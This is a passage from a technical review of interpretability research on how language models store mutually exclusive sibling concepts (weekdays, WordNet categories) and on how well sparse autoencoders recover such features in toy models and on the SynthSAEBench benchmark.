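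*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) concludes that the days on the weekday circle behave more like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle than like points on a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's position toward the previous day, which is some evidence for a continuous scale. If the circle were a continuous scale, it would store one quantity, and counting its features would make little sense.

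Gupta and colleagues moved the activation vector for a weekday around the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on a late layer. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Time of day moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as time of day did. When they moved "Wednesday" up to halfway toward a neighboring day in a sentence about a train, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

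This makes the circle more relevant to capacity, since it holds seven exclusive values in a plane. A simplex would need six dimensions for seven values, while the circle code for binary features needs two and requires vectors only 1.6 times as long as perpendicular ones. But the activation vectors for the days may differ in directions outside the plane, so the circle alone doesn't prove that the model stores them in two dimensions.

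Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that mention two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation vectors at the end of these sentences stayed close to one day or the other, rather than lying between them as they would if the plane represented both days by adding their vectors. When both days were equally likely, the vectors were 21% to 27% closer to the center than when the day was certain, but their angle to the nearest day was about the same. We would expect this from a code that holds one sibling at a time, but it is not conclusive, because the model can keep the second day in other dimensions or look it up at its earlier position in the sentence.

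Weekdays are an unusual set of sibling concepts because there are few of them and they have a fixed order. The evidence for separate states also has limits. Part of the uneven sensitivity comes from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves, and Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies states that a model normally uses.

### Overlap between siblings and between unrelated concepts

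For ordinary categories, a more general comparison comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They counted how often words appear near each other and found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, after adjusting for frequency. The effect falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. Their fitted formula for the dot product of two words' vectors is

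f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d)

where d is the number of steps. Dividing by f(0) gives the overlap:

| Pair | Steps | Predicted overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bird and animal (child and parent) | 1 | 0.29 |
| bird and fish (siblings) | 2 | 0.085 |
| bird and flower (different branches) | 4 | 0.007 |

Siblings should thus have a positive overlap, about 12 times as large as the overlap between words from different branches. Nava and Wyart sampled many small trees of 15 words each and compared the main directions of variation with this prediction. Both word embeddings and Gemma's output vectors matched it much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The formula also reproduces the nearly right angles between parents and child–parent differences, so those angles don't require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

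Exclusivity cannot explain this difference at the output layer. Only one token can come next, so "bird" excludes "flower" just as strictly as it excludes "fish". If siblings still overlap more, the cause must be something else, such as similar contexts. The sign of the overlap is also evidence against exclusivity, since a toy autoencoder gives exclusive features negative overlaps that a ReLU can remove.

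Sibling concepts can look as if they are stored antipodally in a plot of principal components. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the second principal component gives plants and animals opposite signs, and later components do the same for birds and fish. Principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average, and subtracting the average of any two vectors from each leaves two opposite vectors, however similar they were before. Siblings at opposite ends of a principal component are therefore not evidence that the model uses exclusivity to save space.

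These results concern single words at the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". Park and colleagues note that their whitening works only for the final layer. Features in earlier layers may share space for different reasons, because many of them can be active together and exclusivity varies from pair to pair.

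With such a layer, an experimenter could test whether unrelated concepts incidentally share dimensions. The test would compare pairs that almost never appear in the same text, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, with equally rare and unrelated pairs that sometimes do. If the first kind of pair had more negative overlaps, or if groups of such concepts occupied fewer dimensions, exclusivity would be the likely reason. If only related concepts shared dimensions, the structural explanation would be enough. None of these studies makes that comparison.

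## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders recover siblings that share dimensions

Researchers need the direction of each sibling to measure how siblings share dimensions. A language model's output layer has one vector per token, but nobody knows the feature directions in earlier layers, so researchers usually estimate them with sparse autoencoders. If the autoencoders merge siblings with other features or tilt their directions, the measured overlaps partly reflect the autoencoder instead of the language model.

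A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of values called latents, f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), and reconstructs h as a sum of learned directions weighted by the latents. Standard training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature. Researchers can check this fully only with synthetic data.

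### Two exclusive pairs in a plane

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) starts with a toy autoencoder that has two dimensions and four features. The features form two mutually exclusive pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), and every input contains exactly one feature from each pair. The network stored the two features of each pair in opposite directions along one axis, and the two pairs' axes were perpendicular.

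Each feature was active on half of all inputs, so sparsity can't explain why the features fit, though it might explain why Huang and Hahn's large groups do. Anders and colleagues did not train on independent features for comparison, but antipodal pairs would store independent features poorly if they were active this often.

Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's two-dimensional activation vectors. Most of the learned directions lay on the diagonals between the axes, so a latent responded to a combination such as x₂ with y₁, which they call a composed feature. When the two active features always had equal strengths, only one of five autoencoders found any of the original directions. When the strengths were independent, nearly all settings of the learning rate and the penalty produced diagonal directions.

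The four diagonals also form two pairs of opposites. Someone who saw only the learned directions would correctly count four features in two dimensions but would pair them incorrectly, matching "x₁ and y₁" with "x₂ and y₂". In larger sets, even the count could be wrong. Two sets of ten siblings contain 20 features but allow 100 combinations, so an autoencoder with a latent for each combination would make the network appear to store five times as many features as it does. Anders and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as sets grow, because each combination becomes much rarer than the features in it.

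### Do the data single out the original features?

One commenter on the post objected that the activation vectors contain no information about which axes the experimenters chose, so finding four rotated antipodal directions is a success. The objection is right when the strengths are equal, because every activation vector then lies on a diagonal. Anders agreed that the diagonals were the actual features of that data set.

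With independent strengths, the activation vectors fill a square. A second commenter correctly explained that the diagonals require smaller total activations. To reach the point (x, y), latents along the axes need activations that add up to |x| + |y|, while latents along the diagonals need √2 times the larger of |x| and |y|. The commenter also argued that the diagonals are the square's principal components, but a square has the same variance in every direction, so it has no preferred principal components.

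The table lists the average sum of activations for both solutions, assuming perfect reconstruction.

| Inputs | Original axes | Diagonals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one feature from each pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| one feature from each pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| as in the second row, but 75% of inputs have only one active feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the second case, the original axes can be identified by their independence, though not by the sparsity penalty. A point's position along one axis gives no information about its position along the other, whereas a point at the far end of one diagonal must be at the middle of the other diagonal. Huang and Hahn's method for finding subspaces looks for this kind of independence, so it should recover the original axes.

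Anders and colleagues also tested the third case. The autoencoders found the original directions more often, but not reliably. The post again attributes the failures to the sparsity penalty, but here the penalty favors the original directions, as it does whenever more than about 22% of inputs have a single active feature. More likely, training stopped at a poor solution. Another commenter noticed that many of the autoencoders didn't reach the best solution even by their own training objective, and suspected that training gets stuck easily in two dimensions.

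Anders and colleagues also tried penalizing overlaps between learned directions. This didn't help, because the diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the original directions.

Most sibling sets in a language model are inactive on most inputs, so the third case is more realistic. The current and previous tokens are an exception, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, they have far too many combinations for each to have its own latent.

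### Exclusive features can look more opposed than they are

An autoencoder can also assign a latent to the right feature but get its direction wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this with five synthetic features, one of which is correlated with the other four. The autoencoder could use only 1.8 latents per input on average, although 2.0 features were active. When the correlation was negative, the latents for the other four features included a negative amount of the first feature's direction, and this amount was larger in magnitude when the correlation was stronger. The directions didn't mix when the features were uncorrelated.

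*Feature Hedging* (2025) finds the same effect when an autoencoder has too few latents. A single latent for two anticorrelated features learned one feature minus some of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty did not correct this, but an autoencoder with enough latents learned both features correctly.

A short calculation shows how large the effect is for exclusive features. Suppose two binary features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ and the same frequency p. The autoencoder has one latent, which is active exactly when feature 1 is, and a constant term that it adds to every reconstruction. When the latent is off, feature 2 is active with probability p/(1−p), so the best constant is p/(1−p) times d₂. When the latent is on, feature 2 is never active, so the latent has to cancel this constant. Its best direction is therefore

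d₁ − (p/(1−p)) d₂

The coefficient of d₂ equals the correlation between the two features. At p = 0.25, the learned direction has an overlap of −0.32 with d₂, even though the true directions are perpendicular. At p = 0.01, the overlap is only −0.01, but in a large sibling set, a latent for one member would include a small negative amount of every sibling that lacks its own latent.

This makes negative overlaps between recovered siblings ambiguous. A network that exploits exclusivity should place siblings in opposing directions, but a sparse autoencoder with too few latents can also produce negative overlaps when the siblings' true directions are perpendicular.

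### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest test with known exclusive siblings. It generates activation vectors from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has four levels, and every feature above the bottom level has four children, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree. A child can be active only if its parent is. If several siblings would be active at once, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the rest. On average, 34 features are active per input.

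The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, one for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because the autoencoders that researchers train on language models are probably also too small to represent every feature. The features are numbered from most to least frequent and fill the trees from the top down, so the first 4,096 include the top three levels but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the bottom. An autoencoder that learned exactly these 4,096 features would miss 83% of the bottom-level siblings.

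Two scores measure recovery. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures whether each latent is active on the same inputs as the true feature it matches best. The direction score pairs learned directions with true ones and averages the cosines of the pairs. Both have a maximum of 1.

- Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores, although they reconstructed the activation vectors poorly. Their training requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 512, and so on.
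- BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents in different ways, scored close to each other and below Matryoshka.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. With fewer dimensions, their reconstruction improved while their recovery became worse.

The standard version with a penalty on activations did poorly on all measures in a variant with deeper trees. In the later paper *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders across these five architectures and found direction scores between 0.56 and 0.79.

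| Method | F1 score | Direction score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| best original autoencoder (Matryoshka) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| improved Matryoshka autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 directions trained with the true feature activations | – | 0.87 |
| linear classifiers trained with the true labels | 0.97 | – |

The second and third rows come from the March 2026 post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* and its comments. Claude, an AI model, ran most of the experiments behind the improved version. The post warns that the changes may be tuned too closely to this one benchmark, and tests on language models have so far been inconclusive.

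The linear classifiers detect the 4,096 most frequent features almost perfectly, so the original autoencoders' weaker results were not due to missing information. But detecting a feature is easier than finding its direction. Even with the true activations, 4,096 directions score only 0.87, possibly because they also include parts of correlated features that have no latent.

The direction score matters more for measuring overlaps. A learned direction with a cosine of 0.84 to the true one can contain up to √(1 − 0.84²) = 0.54 of another feature's direction. If that other feature were a sibling, two perpendicular siblings could appear to overlap by 0.54 or −0.54. The error is probably spread over many features, but it is large compared with the true overlaps in this benchmark, where a feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.15.

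Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Three types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 latents, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of two data settings. The problem is harder than SynthSAEBench in one respect, because typical interference between features in random directions is about √(20/100) = 0.45 of a feature's strength, compared with √(34/768) = 0.21.

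### What SynthSAEBench leaves open about exclusivity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, the correlations, the frequencies and strengths of the features, and the depth of the trees. Matryoshka autoencoders generally still recovered the features best. None of the reported variants removes the trees or lets siblings occur together, so the benchmark doesn't show whether exclusivity makes siblings easier or harder to recover. The software can switch exclusion on or off for each parent, so this would be easy to test. The test would have to keep feature frequencies fixed, because exclusion makes siblings rarer unless the generator compensates.

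The benchmark also can't show whether networks exploit exclusivity, because no network learned the benchmark's feature directions. The generator draws them at random and then makes them closer to perpendicular, without regard to the trees, so siblings overlap no more than unrelated features do. If a language model stored siblings in antipodal pairs or other tight arrangements, scores on this benchmark might not predict how well an autoencoder would recover the siblings.

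Chanin used the same data to check Targeted Probe Perturbation, a benchmark that comes closer to measuring whether siblings can be separated. It trains one classifier for each of several alternatives, such as four professions, then switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and tests whether the others still work. For the synthetic version, Chanin used groups of four exclusive siblings from the bottom of the trees.

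At the standard setting, which switches off ten latents, the benchmark's score had a correlation of −0.03 with the direction score across the 35 autoencoders for siblings among the first 4,096 features. The correlation was 0.42 for siblings outside that range, which the autoencoders mostly shouldn't represent. Switching off 500 latents raised the first correlation to 0.60, but on a real language model the benchmark's score at that setting fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using it. A low score on professions in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the way the model stores them makes them inseparable.

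### Overlap weighted by co-occurrence

Even accurately recovered directions don't show how much their overlaps matter. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that includes how often latents are active together. For two latents i and j, their effective interference is

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the dot product of the two learned directions, π is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those inputs.

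Researchers trained four types of sparse autoencoder on activations of the language model Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with 40 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap between learned directions increased, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. The autoencoders thus reduced overlap mainly among latents that were active together.

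Costa and Tolooshams explain this with a simplified autoencoder that has no bias and uses the same directions of length 1 to read and to write. When an input activates exactly two latents, a small training step on it almost always reduces any overlap between them. Latents that are never active together never receive this correction. In the trained autoencoders with the same restrictions, latents that were often active together had overlaps near zero. With a bias, adjustable lengths or separate reading directions, many of these latents kept positive overlaps instead. This resembles the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found in word data.

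π is zero for exclusive latents, so their effective interference is zero however much they overlap. The measure therefore includes only simultaneous interference, and a network still has to remove alternating interference with a threshold or some other mechanism. Costa and Tolooshams leave this step out of their theory, which assumes that the active latents are already known.

A low value is also weak evidence that exclusivity matters, because independent features that are rarely active produce low values too. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs at strength 1, an overlap of 0.3 gives an effective interference of 0.00003. Co-activation is even rarer for latents in these autoencoders. If all 16,384 are in use, an average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. Distinguishing strict exclusion from independence for latents of average frequency would require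 about 500,000 tokens with no co-activation.

Latents can also exclude each other when the underlying concepts don't. If an autoencoder divides "beagle" between two latents, one for beagles in stories and one for beagles in breed guides, they would rarely be active together and would probably have similar directions. They would look like exclusive siblings that share a dimension, even if the language model had only one beagle feature. Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure describes learned latents rather than true concepts, and that it can't identify this kind of splitting.

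Despite these problems, ρ and π could help test whether language models pack exclusive features more tightly. Researchers could check whether latents that are never active together have more negative overlaps than equally frequent latents that co-occur as often as chance predicts. The tilt caused by anticorrelation would also produce some negative overlaps, and SynthSAEBench could serve as a control for this. Its true directions do not depend on exclusivity, so any extra negative overlap between recovered siblings there must come from the autoencoder. Only a larger effect in the language model, measured with the same type of autoencoder and comparable frequencies, would suggest that the model itself packs exclusive features more tightly.
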